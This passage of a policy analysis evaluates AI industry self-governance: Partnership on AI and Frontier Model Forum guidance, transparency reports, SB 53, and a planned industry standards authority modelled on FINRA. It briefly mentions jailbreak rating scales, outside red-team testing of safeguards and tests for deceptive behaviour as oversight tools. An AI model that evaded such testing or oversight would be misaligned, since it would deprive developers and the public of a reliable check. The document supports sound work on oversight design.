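Firefly, Adobe's image generator, is the best candidate for a product that changed because of either body's guidance. According to a summary of Adobe's case on the Partnership on AI's page *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery*, the framework gave Adobe guidance on disclosure, which Adobe followed by building Firefly with both visible and embedded signs that a picture is synthetic.

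This is weak evidence of influence. Adobe released a public test version of Firefly in March 2023, only a month after the Partnership launched the framework. In the framework, the Partnership recommends C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a picture came from, but Adobe had already helped found the group behind that standard in 2021. Adobe would probably have built in disclosure anyway, and its earlier work may have influenced the framework more than the framework influenced Firefly.

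Other cases are no stronger. Meta changed how it labels AI content, but the Partnership's own summary attributes the change to feedback from users. A convincing case would include the company's original plan, the advice that led it to reconsider, and the product it then released. Supporters could supply this without revealing much, since most already describe their labelling policies publicly.

It is also unclear whether either body has ever disciplined or expelled a member. No headline in the Frontier Model Forum's news list announces an expulsion, and the Partnership's 2025 annual report doesn't mention one, but a quiet removal might not appear in either. The Partnership would struggle to discipline a supporter for breaching the framework, because it doesn't check for breaches.

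### What model developers did with the Partnership's advice

In 2023 the Partnership published guidance for companies that release foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. It is advice, and no company had to sign it. But the Partnership later checked how far companies were following practices of the kind it recommended, which many advisory bodies never do.

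In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya examined what 12 model providers had made public by November 2024 about the effects of their models after release. The Partnership had used a working group and a workshop to identify 18 processes that help document these effects. Pratt and Tanjaya rated the adoption of 17, leaving out one in which model providers may not play the main role.

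| Level of adoption | Providers that had adopted the process | Number of processes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 12 | 3 | Systematically reporting incidents to a third party; tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders |
| Low | 1 to 3, or only partial adoption | 8 | Statistics on how people use the model; effects on workers and the environment |
| Medium | 4 to 6 | 4 | Monitoring for incidents; disclosing outside researchers' access |
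| High | 7 to 12 | 2 | Disclosing a way to send feedback; disclosing funds committed to the study of social effects |

Eleven of the 17 processes (65%) were at the two lowest levels. The scale is fairly generous, since adoption by seven of 12 companies counts as high and Pratt and Tanjaya did not judge how well a company carried out a process. The two processes with high adoption also carry little risk for a company. It can announce a feedback form without revealing what users complained about, whereas reporting incidents to a third party gives a regulator or a lawyer information to use against it.

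Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where companies had a business reason, such as collecting feedback that helps train the next model. They also found "finger-pointing", in which each organisation expected another to take responsibility. But they caution that low adoption may mean a process is hard to carry out. Developers often cannot see how people use open models, which users can download and run on their own computers. Privacy law and contracts with business customers limit what developers of other models can share.

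The results don't show whether belonging to the Partnership makes a difference, because the published levels combine all 12 providers. Six of them (the Allen Institute for AI, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) appear on the Partnership's 2025 list of partners. Pratt and Tanjaya shared their supporting evidence in a spreadsheet, so the Partnership could easily compare those six with the rest. Less encouragingly, their main example of good reporting on how people use a model is Anthropic, which is not a partner.

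The study's figures are also more fairly read as a baseline for later comparison than as a record of broken promises. Some of the processes came out of the same project that measured them, so companies had little time to respond.

The Partnership on AI's follow-up, *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), covers 13 providers and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, names the providers, which now include Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek, and puts the number of processes at 19. Seven of the 13 are partners. The Partnership rated the leading companies' progress as significant on sharing usage information and moderate on the other three practices: researching social effects, reporting incidents and sharing feedback. It rated the remaining companies' progress as limited on incidents and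 moderate on research and feedback. Its summary rates their progress on usage information as limited in one table and moderate in another.

These ratings measure change since 2025, while the earlier levels measured how many companies had adopted each process, so the two are not directly comparable. The gaps are clearer than the trend. Companies report AI-related child sexual abuse material, but the public still can't tell how common other kinds of misuse are. Providers have warned about risks to entry-level jobs but have not published research on the abuse of workers or on how they source labour.

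*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers' openness, is less encouraging. It reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes in the test, which added new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Still, the subjects on which companies were most secretive included the usage and effects of models after release, which are the subjects of the Partnership's progress reports.

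One possible reason, according to interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), is that developers often gave low priority to disclosing information such as the origin of their data and the labour behind content moderation, unless disclosure helped people adopt a product or a regulation required it. This agrees closely with what Pratt and Tanjaya found about business incentives. Both findings point to the same weakness in voluntary advice, which works best when companies already have a commercial or legal reason to do what it recommends.

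On the scale from 0 to 3, the Partnership merits a 1 for coverage, since companies follow some of its guidance but most of the processes it measured had few adopters. It merits a 2 for efficacy because reporting incidents and usage would help outsiders detect harm if every company did it, although the guidance leaves clear gaps. It merits a 1 for enforcement. The progress reports are a real start on monitoring, but they rely on what companies choose to publish, and a rating for the whole field puts little pressure on any one company. The Partnership could name in its main findings the companies that adopted each process, and give companies a chance to reply, while losing almost nothing except the goodwill of those with the worst results.

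### The Forum's guidance on safety frameworks

The Forum's main subject is safety frameworks, documents in which developers set out in advance how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Each developer names abilities that would be intolerable without strong safeguards, such as helping people with only basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. It also explains how it will test for these abilities and what it will do if a model has them. By September 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, most of them about these frameworks or the tests and safeguards they rely on.

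The Frontier Model Forum's technical report on outside assessment, *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, gives guidance on three kinds of work outsiders can do. They can confirm a developer's own assessment by repeating its tests or examining its reasoning. They can test the model with their own methods, including trying to get around its safeguards. They can also supply expertise or staff the developer lacks.

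The Forum's advice is technically useful. It suggests concentrating repeat tests on results close to a threshold. If a model scores just below the threshold for dangerous skill in biology, for example, a small scoring mistake could decide whether the public gets it without extra safeguards. The Forum also warns that a test meant to measure the ability to build a weapon may instead measure ordinary knowledge of microbiology, and that a developer may treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

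The Forum's report recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate" and describes members' practices "rather than prescribed standards". Members differ in why and how they use outside assessors, and a company that never hired one would not contradict the report. Some of this caution is justified, because few organisations can do such work securely and repeating all the tests takes a lot of time and computing power. The Forum could still set a minimum, such as having an outsider repeat the decisive tests whenever a result falls close to a threshold.

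The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) comes closer to a common rule. It describes an "emerging industry consensus" on the threshold at which a model's biological abilities may call for more tests or stronger safeguards. A developer with a much laxer threshold would at least look unusual. However, the consensus is hard to violate while it is still emerging, and the Forum offers only initial guidance on how to decide whether a model has reached that threshold.

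Members have not promised to use the Frontier Model Forum's new scale for rating jailbreaks either. When the Forum released the scale, it published statements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. All five praised the scale, but none promised to rate its own jailbreaks with it. The announcement did not quote Meta. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, so making the scale compulsory would be premature, but members could reasonably promise now to publish ratings for a trial period.

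The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* has more ambitious aims, including creating standardised tests and "reporting requirements". If the Forum imposed such requirements on its members, it would reach the third step. The information-sharing agreement doesn't do this, because members may still withhold warnings.

The Frontier Model Forum's safety conditions for joining are the closest thing it has to a binding rule. It can presumably turn away a company that doesn't meet them, which gives companies that want to join a reason to comply. But judging by their titles, none of the Forum's listed publications assesses whether existing members still meet the conditions, so it is uncertain how far the conditions bind members after admission.

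The Forum's coverage should be rated "unknown" because it publishes no record of which members follow which recommendations. It merits a 1 for efficacy because its advice addresses serious dangers, but every company could comply with much of it while changing very little. It scores 0 for enforcement. Publishing an annual check that members meet the membership conditions would raise that score to 1.

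### What binds the same companies by other routes

All six member firms have published safety frameworks, but they had reasons to do so other than the Forum's guidance. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would develop and publish frameworks. When the Frontier Model Forum introduced its technical reports in April 2025, it counted 12 developers that had published a framework, including all six members. Two of the 12, Magic and NVIDIA, were not among the 16 that made the promise in Seoul, so six of the 16 were missing from the list almost a year later.

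The Seoul commitments show both the value and the weakness of a public pledge. Most of the companies did publish something, but publishing did not guarantee quality. *Wrapping up 2025* summarises the latest index of company safety practices from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and research group that is also one of the Partnership's partners. The institute found that companies' practices were uneven in depth and quality and, despite their public commitments, fell short of standards such as the European Union's code of practice.

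The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it applies to the models companies offer in Europe whether or not they sign. Google agreed to sign in July 2025, while Meta publicly refused. Both companies belong to the Partnership and the Forum, so neither membership committed them to a common position on the most detailed code then available.

California went further in September 2025 with SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes as the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The developer must also assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports, and the state must set up a way to report critical safety incidents, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September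 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The law sets civil penalties for violations and protects employees who report dangers.

| Document | Who stands behind it | Highest step reached | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tenets* | Partnership | Public pledge | Criticism, though a breach is hard to prove |
| Synthetic media framework | Partnership | Duty to report, which each supporter met once | Criticism |
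| 2023 guidance on foundation models | Partnership | Advice, with later progress reports | A worse rating for the whole field |
| Briefs, technical reports and jailbreak scale | Forum | Advice | Very little |
| Seoul commitments | Companies and governments | Public pledge | Criticism |
| EU code of practice | European Union | Public pledge, backed by a law | Having to show compliance with the AI Act in another way |
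| SB 53 | State of California | Penalty | Civil penalties |

An evaluator who sees a Forum member publish a framework in 2026 should therefore hesitate to credit the Forum, because the company may be keeping a promise it made in Seoul or obeying a law. There would be better evidence of the Forum's influence if several members adopted a practice soon after its reports recommended it, and no law or pledge required it. Repeated outside testing of results near a threshold would be a good practice to watch.

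### Private bodies that use outside assessors

Private bodies can require more of their members than reporting. In the Global Network Initiative, the body on privacy and free expression that EFF left in 2013, independent assessors examine how each company handles government demands for data and censorship. The Initiative's board then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow the Initiative's principles and is improving over time. Google, Microsoft and Meta, which helped found the Partnership, belong to the Initiative and have therefore accepted a kind of scrutiny that the Partnership does not impose.

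The Fair Labor Association, which companies, universities and campaigning groups run together, sends assessors into factories that make clothing and other goods. Apple joined in 2012, and the Association then inspected three Chinese factories owned by Apple's supplier Foxconn. Assessors surveyed more than 35,000 workers and found that many had worked more overtime than Chinese law allowed. Foxconn agreed to reduce their hours. The inspection was more credible than any case study Apple could have written about its own supply chain.

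Both models have limits. An assessor can't evaluate what a company isn't allowed to reveal, such as the secret government orders that led EFF to leave the Initiative. A factory inspection covers only a few sites on a few days, and managers who expect an inspection can prepare for it. Companies also provide much of the money for such bodies, as they do for the Partnership.

AI guidance would sometimes be easier to audit than a factory. To test the rule about hidden markers, an assessor could generate 1,000 pictures with each supporter's tool, count how many carried a marker, upload them to several platforms and count again. If 980 pictures had a marker before uploading but only 300 had one afterwards, readers would know which companies to question. The assessor would need no confidential information, and the Partnership could pay for the test from its existing budget. Checking a safety framework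 is harder because the assessor needs access to unreleased models and dangerous test questions, but a few trusted organisations already do this kind of work.

Outside assessment does not guarantee that a private body protects anyone. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that studied multi-stakeholder initiatives for a decade, worked with Duke University on a database of their rules. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center's *The New Regulators?* (2017) examined how the initiatives are governed, how they hold companies to account and whether outsiders can complain to them. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 initiatives that set standards relevant to human rights. It covered the scope of each standard, how compliance was checked, the procedures for complaints and remedies, and the evidence of effects on people's rights.

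MSI Integrity concluded that "this grand experiment has failed", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs*. It judged that the initiatives did not protect people from corporate abuses, hold companies accountable for them or give victims access to a remedy. The Centre's *MSI Integrity report finds corporate oversight initiatives fail to detect remedy abuses* (2020) adds that MSI Integrity found voluntary regulation insufficient even when civil society takes part. For the Partnership, this means that a broad membership does not make up for weak enforcement.

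In *Rethinking MSIs*, its reply to the review, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic answered the suggestion that it was time to bury such initiatives with "not so fast". There is a reasonable case for caution, because an initiative may fail to protect workers fully and still leave them better off than they would have been without it, and because the 40 initiatives dealt with human rights, not software design. The review is therefore strong evidence against relying on such bodies for protection, but weaker evidence that companies would behave just as well without them.

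MSI Integrity also thought these initiatives could be important places for learning, dialogue and building trust. That describes most of what the Partnership does. The synthetic media framework is a decent way for a broadcaster, a rights group and a toolmaker to learn from one another's cases, but someone whose face appears in a fake video needs a platform to remove it, and the Partnership can't order that. MSI Integrity's review doesn't apply directly to the Forum, which has no civil-society members, but it gives no reason to expect better enforcement from a body without them.

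### Whether soft law becomes binding later

Defenders of both bodies can reply that a rule need not bind anyone at first. Soft law, meaning written norms that no court or regulator enforces, may still matter if legislators copy it into statutes or professionals come to regard following it as part of doing their job properly. On this argument, an evaluator who looks only for penalties will miss the main effect, because it comes years later and is credited to others.

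The history of safety frameworks supports the general argument for soft law. In September 2023 Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published early versions of the idea, Anthropic as a voluntary policy and METR as a proposal. The 16 companies made their pledge in Seoul eight months later, and by April 2025 the Forum counted 12 published frameworks. California made the practice a legal duty in September 2025, two years after those first versions.

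The Forum's part in this history looks small. In its annual report, it claims a "key role in pioneering" the frameworks, but its first brief on what they should contain appeared in November 2024, 14 months after METR and Anthropic published theirs and six months after the Seoul pledge. The Forum's introduction to its technical reports cites METR and Anthropic for the earliest work. Individual members clearly were pioneers, and the Forum may have helped them privately, but its publications mostly compared and explained an existing practice. California's legislators could have taken the idea from Anthropic's policy or the Seoul commitments rather than from the Forum.

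The Partnership's best claim to influence on public rules is also modest. According to its 2025 annual report, a document from NIST, the US standards institute, cites Pratt and Tanjaya's study. The citation shows that officials read the study, but not that they changed a rule because of it.

Incident reporting is a harder case for defenders of soft law. In November 2024, none of the 12 providers was systematically reporting incidents to a third party, although the Partnership thought they should. Less than a year later, California passed a law that created a duty to report critical safety incidents and set up a channel for doing so, though it covers a narrower range of incidents than the Partnership wanted. Pratt and Tanjaya had recommended that policymakers consider rules where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest.

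Professional habit can sometimes bind companies without a law. Pratt and Tanjaya describe model cards, short documents about what a model is for and how it performed in tests, as well established. Engineers expect to write them and customers expect to read them. But the fall in the transparency index suggests that habits of disclosure can weaken as competition grows, even allowing for changes in how the index is scored. Unlike a legislature, which has to repeal a law in public, a company can drop a voluntary practice without telling anyone.

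Soft law can also limit what later laws require. California requires a large developer to follow a safety framework, but the developer writes the framework and chooses its own thresholds. The companies had already designed roughly this arrangement for themselves. A legislature without this model might have set limits on acceptable risk or required an outside audit, but it might equally have passed no law.

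The Forum may become more influential now that SB 53 requires developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The Forum's reports are an obvious place to look for such practices. A court or regulator judging whether a framework was adequate might then turn to documents that six companies wrote about their own conduct and that none of them had to follow. At least three of the six seem to want a body with more power over its members. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports plans for one modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

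## The standards authority planned by three AI companies in 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to set up a private authority that would write safety standards for the most capable AI models. They would base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. A self-regulatory organisation is funded by its industry and can set rules for its members and punish breaches. It usually operates under a public regulator, but the three companies' current plan does not include one.

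### How FINRA polices brokers

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It writes rules for brokers, monitors trading for manipulation and insider dealing, licenses individual professionals and resolves disputes. It oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, supervises FINRA. Smith (2026), FINRA's head of complex investigations, told Congress in April that FINRA supports the SEC in overseeing most of the country's broker-dealers.

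Unlike the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum, FINRA can impose penalties. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that such bodies can investigate members, rule on violations, fine firms and exclude them from the market. Since most brokers can hardly do business without belonging to FINRA, expulsion may force a firm out of the industry.

The securities industry funds FINRA, but FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. They add that critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors' conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from public priorities.

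A regulator with strong powers may not use them. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but did not apply the label to any firm in the first year. SLCG, a securities litigation consultancy, thought at least 13 deserved it. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. An AI authority could have the same trouble with fines, because the companies it would police are much richer than most brokers.

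### From federal supervision to a private plan

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) traces recent interest in a federally supervised self-regulatory organisation for AI to Thomas's own proposal in April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google started from different positions. In June, each published a framework for federal regulation, and only Google's adopted the FINRA structure. On a Lawfare podcast, Kat Duffy said that Anthropic's chief executive had proposed something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency, and that OpenAI's had called for yet another design.

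On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes an American standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier, then test those models for dangerous abilities in cyberattack and biology and for signs of deception. At first, developers would voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

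"Up to" 30 days sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company could comply by handing over its model the evening before release. The most ambitious power comes later in the essay, where Hassabis suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) gave this power as much prominence as the tests.

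Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the proposal, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, thought it better than direct government regulation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. According to Kahn, Bloomberg soon reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that would put the new body under the SEC.

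Accounts of the Treasury plan differ, either because the plan changed or because one of them is wrong. Gadinis (2026) wrote in September, in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, that the body would report to a Treasury official. The draft executive order that would have created such a body failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to 财联社's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), a Chinese newswire report, officials had in effect shelved the order before the end of the summer, and disagreement within the AI industry had also held up the public-private scheme the companies hoped for.

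Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began meeting in July. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed the talks in mid-September, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming its chief executive.

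By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a launch, a charter or an appointment. OpenAI has confirmed the talks, but nearly everything else known about the authority comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters in September. The companies may have changed the plan since.

### What the authority would do

According to reports that Stan summarises, the authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certifying auditors would be the biggest change from what the Partnership and the Forum do now. The Forum recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", whereas an authority could specify who is competent to do it and which tests they should run.

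However, certifying auditors does not in itself require companies to hire them. Stan notes that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers, so it is uncertain whether a company would have to submit to an audit, publish the result or delay a model that failed. It is also unclear who would pay for the authority and whether anyone from outside the companies would sit on its board.

None of the three companies seems to have publicly explained why the Frontier Model Forum, which already has a mandate to support standards development, could not do this work. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the Forum among the standards efforts the company contributes to, alongside an international standards committee and a NIST-led consortium. The Chinese newswire mentions the Forum only as an earlier example of self-regulation.

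The three companies may be planning a new authority rather than using the Forum because Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also sit on the Forum's board. They would need those companies' agreement to give the Forum powers over its members, and Meta has already refused to sign the EU code of practice. A new authority also avoids having a trade association certify its own members' auditors, though it would have the same conflict of interest if the three companies controlled it. Microsoft's absence from the reported plan is harder to explain, since its chief executive backed Hassabis's idea.

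The two bodies could also divide the work. The Forum could keep comparing methods and exchanging confidential warnings, while the authority turned some of the Forum's advice into requirements. This would strengthen the case for giving outsiders a say in the Forum.

### The plan against the seven criteria

The scale from 0 to 3 suits bodies with a record. The authority is still a plan, so a fairer test is whether the companies have met each criterion, failed to meet it so far or left it undecided.

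| Criterion | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Unmet | The reported working group consists of three companies |
| Procedural fairness | Undecided | No rules on votes, vetoes or board seats are public |
| Consensual orientation | Undecided | Nothing shows whether any company changed position because of an argument |
| Transparency | Unmet | The companies have published no charter, draft or list of participants |
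| Coverage | Undecided | Three developers are involved, and others might join or refuse |
| Efficacy | Undecided | The tasks suit severe risks, but the standards don't yet exist |
| Enforcement | Undecided | Certified auditors could check compliance, but no penalty is known |

The authority hasn't launched, so it could hardly have met the output criteria, and marking them undecided is not a criticism. The two criteria marked unmet are a criticism, because they concern how the companies are drafting the plan now. The companies could publish a draft charter and invite outsiders into the working group without waiting for a launch or a law. Doing this early would also be easier, because people who join later, as the Partnership's outside directors did, usually have to argue against choices already made.

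### How enforcement could improve while inclusion stays the same

Suppose the three companies sign a contract in which each promises to have a certified auditor test every new frontier model, and to pay $100 million if it releases one without a test. A year later, one company skips a test and pays. The authority would deserve a high score for enforcement, well above anything the Partnership or the Forum has achieved. But the three companies would still have chosen the tests, and nobody else could have added one.

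If the tests covered biological weapons and cyberattacks but not hiring software, a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system would gain nothing from the $100 million penalty. The applicant might be worse off, since a company that must pass one set of tests has a reason to move staff away from problems that nobody audits. Nguyen and colleagues expect such narrow testing to damage the body's standing, because the public would not trust an evaluator that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and left out jobs, privacy and inequality.

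Hassabis's board would extend beyond the three companies to independent experts and open-source developers, but these are still mostly technical people. Technical expertise may be enough to judge whether a test measures what it should, but it is not enough to decide whether to slow the whole field, which means weighing a danger to everybody against, for example, the wait for a new medicine. Hassabis accepts that society's larger questions about values should not be left to technologists, but treats those questions as separate from the standards body's work. *Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues instead that AI safety requires public power and a say for workers and civil society.

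Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over who writes them. He has a commercial interest in the answer, but audit costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $5 million audit would take 5% of the revenue of a company with sales of $100 million and 0.025% of the revenue of one with sales of $20 billion. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most small companies but not one that catches up with the leaders, the competitor they have most reason to fear.

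The authority could begin to make its rules less favourable to large developers by giving smaller companies a vote on testing costs, and it could begin to give people affected by the models a voice by reserving seats for their representatives. It would need both changes, because adding Cohere would not give job applicants a voice and adding a union would not stop the rules from favouring large developers. Neither change would require weaker penalties.

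### The case for an independent standard-setter

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks an AI regulator should not be part of the government. He argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House. A president could therefore dismiss an AI regulator who displeased him. On this view, a body under the SEC would be no safer, because the SEC also answers to the president.

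He also thinks the companies already have much of what they need. Through its review of sensitive uses, Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and publicly reported finding a jailbreak. In his view, the companies lack a common written standard and independent auditors to check that each of them meets it.

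His precedent is accounting. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for 25 years, he says, it was "a club". The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. From 2001 the members of its standard-setting board worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

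This gives hope that a body founded by industry can become independent, but the current plan looks more like the accountants' club of 1973 than their board of 2001. The accountants reformed because a public regulator withheld something they wanted, and other governments later made their standards compulsory. If the AI authority has no link to government, it is hard to see who would apply that pressure. Customers and insurers might, by refusing models without a certificate, but they would mostly care about risks to themselves.

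Nguyen and colleagues are open to a FINRA-like body that reports to the SEC, and think its design matters more than its legal form. Their first condition is to separate three functions from the start: writing the safety specifications, building the testing infrastructure and carrying out the evaluations. Only neutral funders from outside the industry should pay for the specifications. Companies could fund testing tools that all evaluators share. The planned authority would probably fail this condition if the three companies paid for it, since it would both write the standards and certify the auditors.

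They also list problems that independence alone would not solve. An evaluator needs guaranteed access to models, which companies now grant one release at a time under confidentiality agreements. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. The tests are immature, and a certificate may mean little once a company updates the model. A government agency would face these difficulties too, so they don't justify leaving the companies alone.

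In response to the worry that industry would capture a supervised self-regulatory organisation, *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying. The organisation would replace this, it argues, with a formal public process in which government and outsiders have defined roles. That is optimistic, since companies could still lobby as well. More importantly, the argument depends on supervision. The three companies cannot use it to defend their present plan, which gives government no role and promises none to outsiders.

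### Objections from finance and constitutional law

Steele wrote *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) for the Roosevelt Institute a day before the plan for a private authority became public. He accepts that self-regulatory organisations could play a narrow part in governing AI, but warns against letting them replace public oversight. He is also concerned that the rules could entrench a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense.

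Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the credit rating agencies that rated them, so a strict agency risked losing customers to a lenient one. Nguyen and colleagues see this as the closest parallel to AI companies paying their own evaluators. Certification would not remove the problem if each developer could still choose its auditor. The authority could collect the fees in a common fund and assign auditors itself, and the companies would lose little beyond control over who audits them.

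Other critics want government to write the rules as well as supervise them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a federal authority must have the final say over standards and that agencies must penalise developers who fall short. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) called on Congress to establish a new expert agency in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They compare the government's habit of stretching old laws to fit new technologies with the shortcuts that programmers take under deadline and have to fix later. Putting an AI body under a regulator of stockbrokers looks like such a shortcut. A new agency would have a clearer public mandate, but it would need an act of Congress, and Gadinis's objection about presidential control would still apply.

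In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas lists reasons to give private experts substantial authority: government has less expertise than the labs, its procedures are slow, and other countries may accept an independent evaluator more readily than an American agency. He nevertheless calls the case for delegation incomplete, because audited self-regulation has a history of failures and faces constitutional barriers that its advocates may underestimate.

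One such barrier concerns private bodies that exercise government power. American courts have generally been more willing to accept such bodies when a public agency can review their decisions. The issue would become serious if Congress made the authority's certificate a condition of selling a frontier model, because a private decision could then keep a company out of the market. SEC review would help answer the objection, but it would also bring back the presidential control that Gadinis wants to avoid.

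A purely voluntary authority would largely escape this constitutional problem, since it would hold no government power. It might still raise questions under competition law if three rivals agreed to delay their products. And it could bind only companies that joined, so a developer that thought the tests too strict could stay out and release its model anyway.
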